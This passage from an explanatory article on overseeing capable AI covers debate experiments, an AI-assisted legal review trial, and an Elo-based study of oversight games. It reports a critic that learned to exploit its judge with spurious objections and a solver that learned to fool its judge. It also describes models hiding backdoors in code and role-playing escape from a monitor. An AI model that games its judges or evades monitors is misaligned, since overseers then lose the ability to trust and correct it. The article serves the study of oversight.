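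Wells and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment in 2026. They found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of the easier problems before training began. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

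### Help from an assistant that doesn't argue

People and AI systems tend to make different mistakes, so together they can in principle do better than either alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*. An AI can help a person judge each case, or a company can send each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right.

A trial with law students tested AI help that keeps a person in charge of every case. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a *default judgment* against them. According to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes per debt case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should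 have prevented it.

They then had 66 law students review such cases. Each student received 12 cases, had up to 10 minutes for each, and decided whether it met seven requirements. Some students worked alone, and others saw an AI assistant's recommendations. The analysis covers 204 case evaluations in each condition.

Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often on average and spent 25.9% less time on each one. On whether the evidence supported the balance the creditor claimed, aided students were right 95% of the time, compared with 86% for unaided students. In 18 of the evaluations, the creditor was asking for more than its original complaint allowed. Unaided students caught 11 of these and aided students caught 17. In 11 evaluations, a defect should have stopped the judgment altogether. Unaided students caught eight of these and aided students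 caught nine, a difference too small to show that the assistant helped with the worst errors.

Worledge and colleagues designed the assistant to make checking quick, because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations led people to accept wrong recommendations and that evidence they could check reduced the problem. The assistant first picked out quotations and tables from the case files, and the system confirmed that they appeared there. The assistant then wrote a recommendation with links to the pages it cited. Aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

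The experiment may have somewhat understated the unaided students' ability, because the website marked any requirement they hadn't finished after 10 minutes as satisfied. Some of their errors could therefore reflect slow reading. But they also had a checklist and more time per case than court staff usually have. The session lasted only four hours, too short to show whether people would come to trust the assistant too much after months of use.

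In the default-judgment trial, students with the assistant beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and the researchers did not show that these margins were statistically significant. This result is still better than most. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

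A simple calculation shows why it is hard for a person to improve on a good AI. Suppose the AI alone is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right answers. The two together do better than the AI alone only if

(1 − a)c > aw.

The more accurate an AI is, the fewer of its right answers a reviewer can wrongly overrule before the pair does worse than the AI alone. If the reviewer corrects half the AI's mistakes and the AI is right 90% of the time, she can wrongly overrule at most about 5.6% of its right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

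The reviewer can still be useful, because the formula counts all mistakes equally, while the payment company would accept refusing a few good changes by mistake to stop one leak of customer records. She is also still needed if the company can't assume that the AI is trying to be accurate. But measuring whether people improve with an assistant doesn't show whether they add anything to what it does alone. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, for example, the testers' refusals would have added almost nothing to what auto mode blocked.

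### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels and three co-authors studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system pulls ahead. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it, with language models in both roles. Each model received an *Elo* rating for each role, like the ratings of chess players. The chance that the overseer wins is

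p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H the opponent's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They proposed that skill at a game stays flat until a model has enough general ability to play it, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. Skill roughly followed this pattern in a counting game in which models wrote programs to play against each other.

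They then fitted such lines for four oversight games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer among the players.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the code for it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor.

In Debate, greater general ability helped judges but did not help debaters win. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than inspectors, mainly because stronger models more often produced backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

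For a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These estimates assume a chain of increasingly capable overseers, with the most favourable number of steps. Larger gaps gave lower estimates.

At this gap, the estimate for Debate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. The estimates for the other games are much lower, but random players almost never win those games.

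No people took part, and the researchers instructed the models to deceive. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue, but skills could level off or start to rise faster. A model that describes an escape in a role-play may also be unable to carry one out. The 9.4% is therefore not the chance that people could contain a real agent. The results still show that a gap that looks modest can leave an overseer with poor odds, and that the odds depend heavily on the task.

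### Where the results agree and where they clash

A single advocate was poor help to judges in several of these experiments. People who questioned a single advocate became more confident but not more accurate, weaker models acting as judges approved too many wrong solutions, and a solver trained without a critic learned to fool its judge. An independent critic improved the results for people, for three of the five pairs of models, and for the solver in training.

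The findings conflict most clearly when the judges are weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after reading debates about science and technology, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became much better at judging solutions to logic puzzles with a critic's help. Sonnet already had most of the facts, and one of its two debaters always had to argue for something false. Opus could solve only 28.8% of the puzzles by itself, and its critic was free to agree with a correct solution. Opus could also check the critic's objection against the puzzle, while Sonnet had only the debaters' competing claims about the world.

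Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is moderate. That would fit Sonnet, which may be too close to the debaters, and Gemma, which may be too weak to follow them. It fits the human judges less well, because their gap was presumably the largest and they still improved.

The findings on rebuttals are easier to reconcile. Rebuttals made no difference to judges of untrained debaters or to the standard judge in the training experiment. They helped when a weakened judge faced a critic that had learned to bluff, because the judge then needed someone to expose the bluff.

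No judge in these five studies had to assess a long agent trajectory. Participants in the debate experiment read at most 600 words of argument. The models judged single solutions to programming, logic or mathematics problems, and the wargame had five steps. The law students had the most to read, about 55 pages per case, but they had a list of seven requirements that showed them what to look for.

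Nobody can give the payment reviewer a complete list like that. In a trajectory of a million tokens, she or her assistant first has to notice the step that matters, and a critic limited to 150 words has to choose one objection from days of work. A test closer to her situation would hide a harmful action in some trajectories of that length and compare how many of these actions people catch alone, how many they catch with an AI's help, and how many the AI catches by itself.
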